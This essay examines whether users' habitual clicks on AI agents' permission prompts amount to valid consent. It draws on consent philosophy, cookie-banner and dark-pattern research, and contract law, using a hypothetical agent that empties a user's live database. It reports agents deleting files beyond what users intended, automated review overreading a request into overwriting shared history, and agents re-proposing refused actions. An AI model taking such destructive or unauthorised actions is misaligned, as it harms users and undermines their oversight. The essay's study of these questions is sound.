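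Watching works best when mistakes are slow or easy to undo. Ines could have watched the screen all afternoon and still been too late to stop a script that empties a database in a second. Claude classified only 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would take two irreversible actions in every 250 on average, although these are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

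By the summer, many users were skipping at least some prompts. In its August article, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a standing permission for some commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

If people have already exempted routine commands, the remaining prompts should be for less familiar ones, and a 97% approval rate would be more worrying. But newcomers have had less time to write such rules and may see a large share of the prompts.

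### When the files are gone

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from sources such as social media and product forums. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, and the others described demonstrated attacks or flaws that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They worked out their categories by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

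They counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, so there was no prompt. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't make the action's effects clear. Six reports fell into both groups. The categories don't include one for users who approved a clear warning because they were tired.

Fatigue may still be responsible for many of the 80. Zhong and colleagues argue that people accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If they are right, approval fatigue does much of its damage before the harmful action comes up, when a fed-up user turns the prompts off. Why each person did this can't be determined from the reports, and some may have turned the prompts off on the first day, before fatigue could set in.

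Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. Another prompt showed a dense chain of commands for changing one word in a file, with an option not to be asked again about that kind of edit. Reading such prompts more slowly would help only users who could also work out what the commands would do, which in the first case means opening another file.

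People post about agents when something has gone wrong, so the collection contains few of the cases where a prompt saved someone's files and can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail. It probably also undercounts careless clicks, since it is easier to complain publicly that an agent deleted your work than to admit that you approved the deletion.

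## What makes consent valid, and does a habitual click qualify?

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's valid consent lifts that duty. Philosophers have worked out the conditions for valid consent mostly by thinking about medicine, research and sex. None of these involves answering sixty permission prompts in an afternoon, but Dougherty intends the main claims to apply elsewhere too.

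### The usual conditions

Bioethicists usually give five conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent to decide, someone must disclose the relevant information, and the person must understand it, act voluntarily, and consent. The influential bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress have a longer list, which the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* reproduces. Their list adds a recommendation alongside the information and splits the last condition into making a decision and authorising someone to carry it out.

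Ines's consent met some of these conditions. Nobody threatened her, and she is a competent adult. The prompt showed the exact command and described it honestly as "Prepare the test data". But it didn't say that the command would empty her live database, and she plainly didn't understand that it would.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) point out in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that competence is always competence to do some particular thing, and that a patient may be able to understand a simple procedure but not a complicated one. Ines can run a business and judge a request to create a folder. She may not be able to judge a script, but the agent shows her the same kind of prompt for both requests.

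Faden and Beauchamp also doubt that the five conditions amount to a definition. A doctor who needs an operation can give well-informed consent without anyone explaining it, and a programmer who wrote the setup script would not need the prompt to describe it. They think the emphasis on disclosure comes largely from malpractice law, because courts need something they can check.

### Real authorisation and effective consent

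Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders doesn't consent in this sense, because they have assented without using their own authority to give permission. Someone who authorises an act also takes on some responsibility for it, and they have to understand that they are doing so.

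In the second meaning, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, a person has consented if they satisfy whatever rules the institution applies. They illustrate the difference with Carol, a well-informed 19-year-old who donates a kidney to her badly injured twin. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent isn't effective because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it had not.

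Ines's consent was effective, since the only rule the software applied was that the user must choose "Yes". But she didn't autonomously authorise the destruction of her database, because she had no idea it would happen. (Contract law has its own, objective test of when a click binds.)

Faden and Beauchamp think that autonomous authorisation should be the standard for judging an institution's rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more genuine authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and lets through fewer approvals that aren't genuine. A rule that accepts every click never rejects a genuine authorisation, but it lets through many approvals that aren't genuine, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. Requiring users to explain each command in their own words would let through far fewer, but it would soon become too burdensome,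 and Faden and Beauchamp accept that this kind of burden counts when an institution sets its rules.

They restrict their analysis to medicine and research, where the term "informed consent" developed. They accept that the term could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as hiring an agent or having an appliance repaired. Ines's click is closer to these than to consenting to surgery, so a standard designed for surgery may be too strict for most of what she approved that afternoon.

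### Consent in the mind

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. Some hold that it is purely a state of mind. Heidi Hurd takes it to be intending that the other person do the act, while Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, takes it to be waiving one's objection to the act. On either account, what a person says or signs is only evidence of consent, although it can affect how much to blame someone who relied on it. Alexander, Hurd and Westen jointly defend the view that consent is a state of mind in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, though they differ slightly over which state of mind it is.

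If they are right, Ines didn't consent to the deletion. She had waived any objection to preparing some test data, but not to losing four months of work.

Her click would then be evidence of her state of mind, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is. Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, and the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. If people approve 97% of wanted actions and 86.4% of unwanted ones, a click multiplies the odds that an action is wanted by 97 / 86.4, or about 1.12. If users would want 99% of the actions an agent proposes, they would want 99.1% of the ones they approve.

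A refusal is better evidence of what a person wants than an approval is. On the same figures, a refusal multiplies the odds that an action is unwanted by about 4.5 (13.6% against 3%). The exact numbers are unreliable because the two groups differed and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Still, people approve almost everything, so an approval can't be strong evidence of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes a similar asymmetry in medical ethics, where a patient's "No" often counts even if the patient lacks the information or capacity to give a valid "Yes".

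### Consent as an act

Other philosophers think that consent has to be expressed. David Owens holds that people must do something intended to communicate their consent. Tom Dougherty used to argue that consent, like promising, requires both the right attitude and communicating it. In a later book, *The Scope of Consent*, he holds that people consent by deliberately expressing permission, or by making a request or giving an invitation, even if nobody notices. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* describes this account and two rivals that he rejects in the book.

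Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, goes further and argues that communicating consent is ordinarily enough, whatever the person privately intends. Bolinger first imagines a world without consent, in which surgery on someone is permissible only if they really want it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that isn't strictly necessary. He seems sincere, but if he is wrong about what he wants, Beth will have seriously wronged him by operating and may owe him compensation. A conscientious surgeon might well refuse. Consent solves this by moving the risk to Arnold, so that Beth hasn't wronged him even if he didn't want the operation. But this works only if Beth can tell whether he has consented, and she can't see his intentions.

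The argument suits software well, because a program can't detect intentions either, and an agent that could never rely on "Yes" would be useless. On Bolinger's account, Ines's click can be real permission even if she wasn't paying attention. But Bolinger adds that such an account needs strict limits on which behaviour counts as communicating consent. It is doubtful that a habitual click would qualify under those limits.

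A habitual act can still be intentional, though. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose without thinking about it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes performing an act intentionally from intending to give consent by performing it, and requires both for consent to be binding. Ines probably meets both conditions. If asked what she was doing, she would have said she was letting the agent continue to the next step. Someone who presses Enter just to clear the box meets the first condition but may not meet the second. If the box appears while they are typing and a keystroke accidentally approves it, they meet neither.

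### The case for the click

People often consent to things they know little about, without anyone objecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a busy nurse who realises that a patient holding out an arm for a blood test knows almost nothing about blood tests. Intuitively, the nurse doesn't owe the patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle. Most of the commands Ines approved were like this. If she didn't know what installing a component means, it would be odd to say the agent wronged her by installing one.

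Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's theory fits such cases. They treat consent as a waiver, in which a person sets aside a particular objection (to being touched, say) for a particular purpose while everyone's other obligations stay in place. Consent is required to prevent wrongs such as assault, deceit and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to them one version of this argument, in which patients don't need to hear about every risk, provided they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. Ines had such access, because the script was in a file she could have opened.

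But Ines had no reason to open the file unless she suspected the command, and its label, "Prepare the test data", put her at ease even though it was honest. Manson and O'Neill also require more than making the file available. Dougherty reads them as requiring successful communication, so that both sides understand what the waiver covers. Ines and the agent shared an understanding, but it was mistaken.

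In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) reject the idea that valid consent must be an autonomous authorisation. They write about clinical research, but their model is general enough to apply to a click. In Bolinger's summary, one person may proceed if they have treated the other fairly and are responding reasonably to what they reasonably believe is an expression of consent. Under this model, researchers and software companies don't have to guarantee what someone else is thinking. However, almost everything depends on what counts as fair and reasonable, and Bolinger describes the model as the barest outline.

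Dougherty gives the most familiar defence of unread consent. People tick a box saying they have read the terms and conditions when everyone knows they haven't. Dougherty thinks that if the terms are of reasonable length, these people take responsibility for their own ignorance and can't later complain that they didn't know. This holds only if the other party has done its duty to disclose and the person has chosen not to learn. Ines's prompt didn't mention the live database, so she couldn't have learned about it by reading the prompt twice. If the agent's maker had a duty to mention the database there, her case fails the first condition.

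Dougherty limits the duty of disclosure to what the party receiving consent could reasonably be expected to know, and compares two researchers who give patients radium enemas. The first, in 1900, discloses every known risk, but nobody has yet discovered the dangers of radiation. The second, in 2000, knows the dangers and doesn't disclose them. Only the second breaches the duty. The agent in the example had not read an old line in a settings file that would have shown the database was live. If it could easily have read that line before proposing to empty anything, its maker's position is closer to that of the researcher in 2000.

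Dougherty also argues that consent can fail because the person wasn't in a good enough position to give it, even if the other party could have done nothing more to help. So Ines's consent might be invalid even if nobody breached a duty to her.

People can also decide to trust someone else's judgement. A patient who lets the doctor choose the treatment has made a decision, and Faden and Beauchamp accept that a person could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all their medical decisions. Ines might likewise have decided that the agent knew more about tests than she did. This is probably the best defence of many real clicks, but it works only if the user did decide to trust the agent and had some idea of how far that trust extended. Someone who read the first ten prompts, found nothing wrong and deliberately stopped reading has made that decision, but someone who still believes they are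 checking each command has not.

### What goes wrong online

People have been clicking through requests for their personal data for decades, and lawyers who study this kind of consent are mostly pessimistic about it. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (van Schaik and Renaud, 2025) reviews the arguments. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that digital consent goes wrong when people give it unwittingly, under coercion, or without the capacity to decide. They argue that consent works best when requests are infrequent, the risks are easy to imagine, and people have a reason to take each request seriously.

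Ines's prompts met at most the last condition, since she had a great deal to lose but nothing on the screen reminded her of it. She had already answered sixty requests, and `npm run setup` was not a vivid warning. The plans that Claude Code presents before starting work come closer to the ideal, and users reject them far more often.

Daniel Solove argues that consent often means little in privacy because each step towards an informed choice can fail. People may not read a policy, may not understand it, may lack the background to judge it, or may choose badly even when they can judge it. The third problem is the main obstacle for Ines. She could read the command and knew roughly what it was for, but to judge it she needed to know which database the script would reach.

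In a later article, *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, and that the law should therefore treat it as something between full consent and none. It would give companies only weak permission, and they would still have duties such as avoiding unreasonable risk. For agents, this would mean a habitual click could permit the ordinary steps of a job but not an unexpected, dangerous one. This fits how people react to cases like Ines's better than treating consent as simply valid or invalid.

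The comparison with privacy is limited because a company that asks for personal data usually wants it for its own purposes, whereas Ines's agent was doing a job she had given it. Her trust in the agent is therefore more reasonable than trust in a data broker would be, but that trust doesn't help her spot an honest mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view in medical ethics on which the demands of consent rise with an intervention's risk, its impact, and how intimate or controversial it is. A nod may be enough for a blood test but not for brain surgery. On this view, the same absent-minded click could be valid consent for sixty commands but not for the next. But someone has to know beforehand which command requires more than a click, and neither Ines nor the agent did.

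### One command, a kind of command, or a risk

A person consents to an action under some description. `npm run setup`, "preparing the test data" and "emptying the live database" all described the same event. Ines agreed to it under the first two descriptions and would have refused it under the third.

Woodard uses the example of someone who lets a friend stay in their summer house, and asks whether the friend may bring a dog. If consent is a state of mind, the answer depends on whether the owner intended to allow the dog. If consent is successful communication, the friend must also have understood that intention. Dougherty rejects both views and bases consent on the evidence that the owner and the friend should accept, including conventions, past dealings and anything the friend has a duty to find out, for instance by asking. The friend has to be surer when a misunderstanding would do more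 harm.

Suppose a host tells a guest "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the guest's dog is a Labrador. On Dougherty's account, the guest may still bring the Labrador, because the permission depends on the public meaning of the words rather than on what the host pictured.

Ines's consent doesn't cover the loss of her database under any of the three approaches. She didn't intend it, the agent didn't take her to be permitting it, and the evidence pointed to a test copy. Dougherty discusses a similar case, in which Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise and Cameron agrees. If Taylor then punches Cameron, Cameron can reasonably complain that they hadn't agreed to that, even though the punch was a surprise.

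Woodard objects that Dougherty's test is very hard to apply because people must weigh conventions, context, personality and stakes, and the two sides will often disagree about what the evidence shows. Automated review has the same difficulty. When Anthropic's reviewing model took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, it identified a real permission but overestimated its scope.

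A standing permission covers a kind of action, which is acceptable in principle. Since 2018, for example, US regulations have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in future trials without consenting to each one. But bioethicists usually object to a general consent to whatever the doctor thinks best. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a related problem with personal data. A voice actor who lets a company train a speech system for audiobooks can't foresee everything the recordings make possible, and the same system could produce hate speech in the actor's voice.

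A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` is just as open-ended. The user probably has a purpose in mind, such as running the project's own scripts, but the software checks only how the command begins. On Dougherty's account of scope, the user may therefore have morally permitted much less than the rule technically allows.

It also matters whether the user can revoke the permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to waive some rights, perhaps including the right to withdraw consent to bodily intrusion. Losing a file is less serious, but a broad permission is still easier to defend if the user can revoke it. The user could not revoke the permission to delete files in a Claude Cowork session.

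Broad consent can be better than narrow consent. Someone who gives an agent a disposable copy of a project, knows that it might wreck the copy and switches off every prompt has made an informed decision, even though they have authorised far more than Ines did, with fewer clicks.

That person accepts a risk, which differs from agreeing to the harm. People who play contact sports accept some risk of concussion without agreeing to be concussed. Perhaps Ines accepted the risk that the agent would make a mistake just by using it. Dougherty thinks that people can accept risks they don't fully understand if they know that something could go wrong, and roughly how likely and how bad it would be. Ines may have known that agents make mistakes, but she couldn't tell how often from sixty harmless commands, and she had no warning that she might lose her whole business record.

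Bolinger's surgery example suggests another limit. Arnold takes on the risk that he is mistaken about what he wants, but not obviously the risk that Beth will operate on the wrong knee. The agent's mistake about the database seems closer to operating on the wrong knee.

All of this assumes that there is somebody to consent to. An agent is software, and it is doubtful that it has any duties Ines could release it from. The most likely recipient of her consent is the company that makes the agent, which would wrong her if its product emptied her database without her permission. Some would say instead that the agent is simply Ines's tool, and that people don't consent to their own tools. If she had typed the command herself, people would call it a mistake without asking whether she had consented. But the agent chose the command and wrote its description, and the more of this an agent does, the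 less it resembles a tool.

### A clear warning that nobody read

The theories' verdicts would differ more if the prompt had been "This will empty the live database" and Ines had clicked "Yes" out of habit without reading it. The table gives the likely verdicts on whether she consented to the deletion.

| Account of consent | What actually happened | The click under a clear warning |
|---|---|---|
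| Faden and Beauchamp: autonomous authorisation | No, because she didn't understand | No, for the same reason |
| Effective consent, where any click counts | Yes | Yes |
| Alexander and Hurd: a state of mind | No | No |
| Dougherty: the expression of her will | No, the deletion was outside its scope | Yes if she chose not to read, doubtful if she had stopped noticing |
| Bolinger: a communicative act | Probably not, as she permitted only what the prompt described | Probably yes |
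| Miller and Wertheimer: a fair transaction | Depends on whether the agent should have checked | Yes if it was reasonable to take the click as agreement |

Only the rule that counts every click as consent clearly makes the deletion consensual in the case as it happened. A clearer warning that Ines didn't read would make no difference if consent depends on what she understood or intended, but it might make the deletion consensual if consent depends on what she and the agent communicated to each other.

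Whether a habitual click is valid consent then depends largely on whether a person who has habituated to prompts has *chosen* not to read them. Dougherty imagines officials who dig up hazardous waste and put up a sign describing the danger. A pedestrian reads only the word "Warning", takes the shortcut anyway and gets hurt. The pedestrian can't blame the officials for his own ignorance of the risks. The example would be closer to an approval prompt if the officials had first put up the same sign on sixty harmless paths and the pedestrian had become habituated to it.

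One could reply that Ines chose the situation, since she could have taken a break, worked on a copy or stopped using the agent. This reply has some force against an expert who knows how quickly attention fades, but less against someone who believes she is still checking.

The fair-transaction model focuses on the company instead. A company that had never measured how people use its prompts might reasonably treat a click as agreement. Anthropic would find that harder to defend, because it has published evidence that people approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown. It could still argue that users had a fair chance to refuse, which some philosophers think is all that consent requires.

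### The customers' claims

If Ines had read the script, understood exactly what it would do and clicked "Yes", then on every account in the table she would have consented to losing her own four months of work. Her consent would not settle whether her customers had agreed to what the script did with their orders and contact details.

Valid consent releases someone from a duty owed to the person who consents. In Dougherty's terms, it covers that person's domain, the area over which they have authority, such as their body and property. Similarly, Faden and Beauchamp describe authorising as using whatever right, power or control one has to give somebody else the right to act. Ines can't hand over authority she doesn't have. If a customer has a claim that the workshop honour an order or look after a phone number, only the customer can waive that claim.

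Ines doesn't need permission for everything that affects a customer. The database belongs to her business, so she can reorganise it or delete records she no longer needs. She could even close the workshop, which would inconvenience all her customers. But she owes it to them to keep her promises and take reasonable care of what they gave her, and emptying the only copy of the records breaches both duties.

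If customers consented in advance through a line in the booking terms saying that the workshop uses automated tools, their consent would raise the same doubts about understanding and scope as Ines's click. Few customers would read the line, and those who did would probably picture software that sends reminders.

The problem is common because agents' actions affect people other than the user. They send emails to people who never chose to deal with an agent, and they edit code that the user's colleagues depend on. Some of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed work on systems that could cause physical or medical harm to people who never see the prompts.

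So even an ideal approval prompt can't settle what the user or the maker owes to anyone else. Who should answer to the customers for the loss is a question about blame. The prompt was useful to them only because it gave Ines a chance to stop the command, and she owed them some care in using that chance.

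## When does the design of a consent request invalidate the consent?

European data protection law has some of the most detailed rules on when a click counts as consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If a request fails any of these conditions, the consent is invalid.

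This test applies when an organisation relies on someone's consent to use data about them, so it doesn't govern most approval prompts. Ines, for example, was letting a tool run commands on her own system. But websites have asked for this kind of consent billions of times, so there is far more evidence about the design of cookie banners than of agent prompts.

### The four conditions

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains what the law requires of a consent banner. For consent to be freely given, people must be able to refuse, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The UK's regulator says a banner breaks the rules if it emphasises "agree" over "reject". Consent must also be specific to a purpose, so a site may offer "accept all" only if people can also choose purposes separately. It must be informed, which means telling people who will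 use their data and why. Finally, it must be unambiguous, which requires a deliberate act, so continuing to browse doesn't count.

Some agent permissions would do badly on this test, such as Claude Cowork's permission to delete files, which users couldn't withdraw from a session. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* illustrates a problem with specificity, using an agent that has permission to read a company's customer records and separate permission to write to its marketing platform. When the agent copies a customer's data from one to the other, it uses the data in a way nobody agreed to, even though it had permission for both steps.

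### The pre-ticked box

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the design of consent requests in a case about an online lottery that Planet49 ran in 2013. The lottery page had two checkboxes below the fields for a name and address. One was already ticked, and it allowed the company to place cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) and use them to track people's browsing for advertising. A German appeal court had found no problem with the pre-ticked box because it thought users would realise they could untick it.

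In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, because consent requires active behaviour. The court reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the tick in place has agreed, since they may not have read the text or even noticed the box. It also held that pressing a button to enter a lottery wasn't consent to cookies, because consent to one thing can't be inferred from agreement to another.

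Clicking "Yes" on an approval prompt is active behaviour, so it passes this part of the test. The judges' worry about unread text still applies, because a habitual click shows that the person noticed a request but not that they read the command. That worry alone can't invalidate a click, or almost no online consent would be valid, and the GDPR expressly allows people to consent by ticking a box.

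Ines's click would be less likely to meet the requirement that consent be informed. The CJEU said that clear and comprehensive information lets users easily determine what their consent will lead to. Ines's prompt didn't let her do that. The judges did not decide whether consent is freely given when it is a condition of entering a lottery, because the German court hadn't asked.

### Experiments on cookie banners

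A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of such designs by varying the cookie banner on a German shopping website. They ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors in total. In one, about 36,000 visitors each saw one of nine designs.

Visitors who answered the cookie banners mostly submitted whatever the designer had chosen for them. Among visitors who either accepted or declined every category of cookie, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% when they weren't. Most visitors ignored both versions and aren't counted in these percentages. Cookiebot, a banner supplier, gave the researchers records of about three million decisions on 2,000 websites, which showed a similar gap (98.84% against 5.59%).

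Highlighting a button had a smaller effect. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", a contrasting colour raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on phones and tablets, and from 21.1% to 26.9% on computers. Users could only accept or ignore this banner, so the result shows that colour attracts clicks, but not that it makes people accept when they would otherwise have refused.

Nouwens and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States and installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. Each person answered 32 pop-ups in eight designs. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the probability of accepting by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93% of cases, people never went beyond the first page.

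The 40 participants were mostly young and well educated, and they are too few to show how large the effect would be for everyone. Utz and colleagues also found that more visitors accepted cookies when they had both "Accept" and "Decline" buttons than when they had only a plain "Accept" link, which seems to conflict with this effect. This is probably because their visitors could ignore the banner, whereas the browser extension showed an ignored pop-up again. An approval prompt is more like the pop-up, because the agent waits until the user answers.

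These studies also illustrate consent fatigue, the weariness from answering too many consent requests. After the pop-up experiment, 25 of the 40 participants said their answers hadn't fully matched their ideal preferences. They most often blamed the interface, including how frequently the pop-ups appeared. In the German study, 44 of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 said they clicked out of habit. Very few visitors answered the survey, so these numbers are weak evidence about the other visitors.

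Some people install browser extensions that remove cookie banners, much as some agent users turn off approval prompts. Removing the banners often leaves people with tracking they might have refused, because many sites track visitors who haven't opted out.

### Consent that a neutral design would not have produced

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested dark patterns on large samples of Americans. In the first experiment, participants were offered a dubious plan to protect their data and prevent identity theft. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", so declining took extra steps. The aggressive version added more screens and confusing questions. Strahilevitz (2022) gave the acceptance rates in slides for California's privacy agency.

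| Design | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the people who accepted under the mild design would have declined under the neutral one. But there is no way to tell them apart from those who would have accepted anyway. A law that invalidates every acceptance given under a manipulative design therefore also cancels some genuine ones. That seems fair, because the company chose the design and can ask again properly.

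The gap between the two columns suggests that about one in eight people shown the aggressive design abandoned the experiment. Very few quit over the mild one, which makes mild dark patterns more attractive to a business. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing increased acceptance the most, while messages urging people to act immediately didn't increase it.

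### How regulators respond

In 2019, Nouwens and colleagues checked the consent banners on 680 popular UK websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: consent required an active click, no boxes were pre-ticked, and refusing was as easy as accepting. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that regulators later fined Google 150 million euros for a banner that showed the option to refuse only after visitors clicked through to a second layer.

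The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published guidelines on deceptive design in social media in 2023. The guidelines describe a category called "overloading", which includes repeating a request until people are too tired to keep refusing.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) suggests that research on cookie banners helped shape the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 25 of the Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lets the European Commission issue guidance on practices such as making one choice more prominent and asking again after someone has already chosen. People often complain about the same practices in agent prompts, but the article covers only services that spread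 their users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and not a programming agent on someone's own computer. It also doesn't apply to practices covered by the GDPR or the EU's law on unfair commercial practices.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission relies largely on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* explains that designs that manipulate people without deceiving them are harder to prosecute, although some experts think the word "unfair" is broad enough to cover them.

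Epic Games agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million over purchases in Fortnite. According to the FTC, a confusing button layout led players to buy items with a single press, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. An agent prompt that appears while someone is typing and treats the next keystroke as approval would have much the same flaw.

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC accusations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it needlessly hard to cancel. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime. Shortly before the trial, a judge had ruled that Amazon broke a law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. Because both companies settled, neither case produced a final ruling on how far a design may steer people.

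In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed limiting how often sites can ask for consent. Sites would have to let people refuse cookies with a single click, and would then have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Browsers would eventually pass on people's preferences automatically. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. According to its work programme, the Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to deal with dark patterns in consumer services more widely.

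### The same features in an agent prompt

**A highlighted "Yes".** If "Yes" is already selected when a prompt appears, the user only has to press Enter. Pressing Enter is an action, but the default may still decide the answer. Visitors to the German website also had to press a button to submit the boxes ticked for them, and the default still decided most answers. Accepting a preselected "Yes" is probably active consent in the sense of *Planet49*, because Enter answers only the question on the screen, whereas Planet49's customers pressed a button to enter a lottery. But a maker that wanted considered answers would have no reason to preselect "Yes".

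People with consent fatigue say they want relief from repeated requests, and a "Don't ask again" option provides it. But placing that option beside "Yes" offers the broadest permission when users are most eager to dismiss the prompt. Since people rarely look past the first page of a pop-up, the prompt itself needs to show the scope of the new rule, as Claude Code tries to do.

**No equally easy refusal.** On a typical Claude Code prompt, "No" is as easy to select as "Yes", but it usually delays the work. The delay isn't a dark pattern in itself, since the user asked for the command not to run. A clearer imbalance is that the prompt offers a lasting "Yes" but no lasting "No". Users who want to block a command permanently have to write a rule in the settings, and the pop-up experiment suggests that few will look for this option.

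**Asking again after a denial.** A website that repeats a refused request is asking for the same thing as before. An agent that asks again may have found a safer way to do the job, as OpenAI's agent sometimes did, or another command with the same effect as the one refused. A rule against repeated requests would miss the equivalent command if it compared only the wording, and would block the safer alternative if it barred all further requests. A better rule would check whether the new action does what the user has just refused.

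### Manipulation and overload

A manipulative request steers people towards one answer and can work the first time they see it. An overloading request may be neutral, but it comes so often or contains so much that people stop considering it. Changing the buttons can fix manipulation, but fixing overload requires fewer or shorter requests, because people become habituated to repeated ones.

Overload and manipulation can overlap, as when someone deliberately repeats a question until people give in. A company's motives can help distinguish the two. A website funded by advertising makes money from each "Accept", while the maker of an agent gains little from the approval of any particular command. But the maker does gain when users let the agent work longer without interruption, so it has a reason to steer them towards "don't ask again" or automated review rather than a single "Yes".

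Ines's case looks like overload combined with missing information. Nothing about her prompt pushed her towards approval, unless "Yes" was preselected. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands can't show how much the layout contributed, because the company reported no comparison with a different layout. Luguri and Strahilevitz could isolate the effect of their designs only because they compared them with a neutral one.

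Rules against dark patterns wouldn't help Ines much. The FTC would have to show that her prompt was deceptive or unfair, which would be hard because its label was honest and its buttons were equally prominent. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits designs that impair people's decisions, which might cover overload, if the article applied to her agent at all. The GDPR's definition of consent suits the problem better because uninformed consent is invalid even if the designer had no bad intent.

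The GDPR's preamble also says that electronic requests for consent must not be unnecessarily disruptive. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board acknowledged that people who face too many requests stop reading them, and said that organisations asking for consent must find ways to deal with this.

Yet requiring specific consent makes overload worse. Among the sites Nouwens and colleagues checked that listed the companies receiving data, the median site listed 315. Where sites described these companies, reading the descriptions would have taken about half an hour on average. An agent that sought specific consent for every step would create the same problem. Maurice Sikkink, whose company Stormly makes data-analysis software, told ITPro that a pop-up for every step would make agents "almost pointless", and that keeping the agent within a clear boundary matters more.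 He has a commercial interest in this view, but cookie banners are good evidence for it.

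## Does an approval click bind the user in law?

Contract law is much easier to satisfy than the GDPR. People can make binding contracts without reading them, because courts go by what someone's words and conduct would reasonably convey to the other side. If an agent shows Ines an order for tyres and she clicks "Yes" out of habit, the seller will usually have a contract with her. Her click doesn't necessarily mean that she agreed to everything else the agent did, or that she gave up any claim against its maker.

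### Judging by appearances

Lawyers call this the objective theory of assent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a standard American example, a Virginia landowner used the back of a restaurant bill to write an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been drinking and meant it as a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. The reasoning resembles Bolinger's argument about consent, since nobody could rely on an agreement if a hidden intention could undo it.

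The duty to read follows from the same idea. Someone who signs a contract or clicks "I agree" generally can't escape the terms by proving that they never read them. The name is misleading, because a person who doesn't read the terms can't be sued for it and only loses an excuse. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the other side lied about the terms, the terms are grossly unfair, or the other side should have realised there was a mistake. A customer who finds a 2,000-euro bicycle listed at 2 euros, for example, can't safely assume that the shop meant to charge that price.

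These rules offer little help to someone who clicks out of habit, since the click looks the same to an observer as a careful one. But a reasonable observer would take the click as agreement only to what the screen presented, so US courts have examined the design and wording of many screens.

### Buttons in court

Most of the leading cases concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The company points to online terms containing such a clause, and the customer denies having agreed to them.

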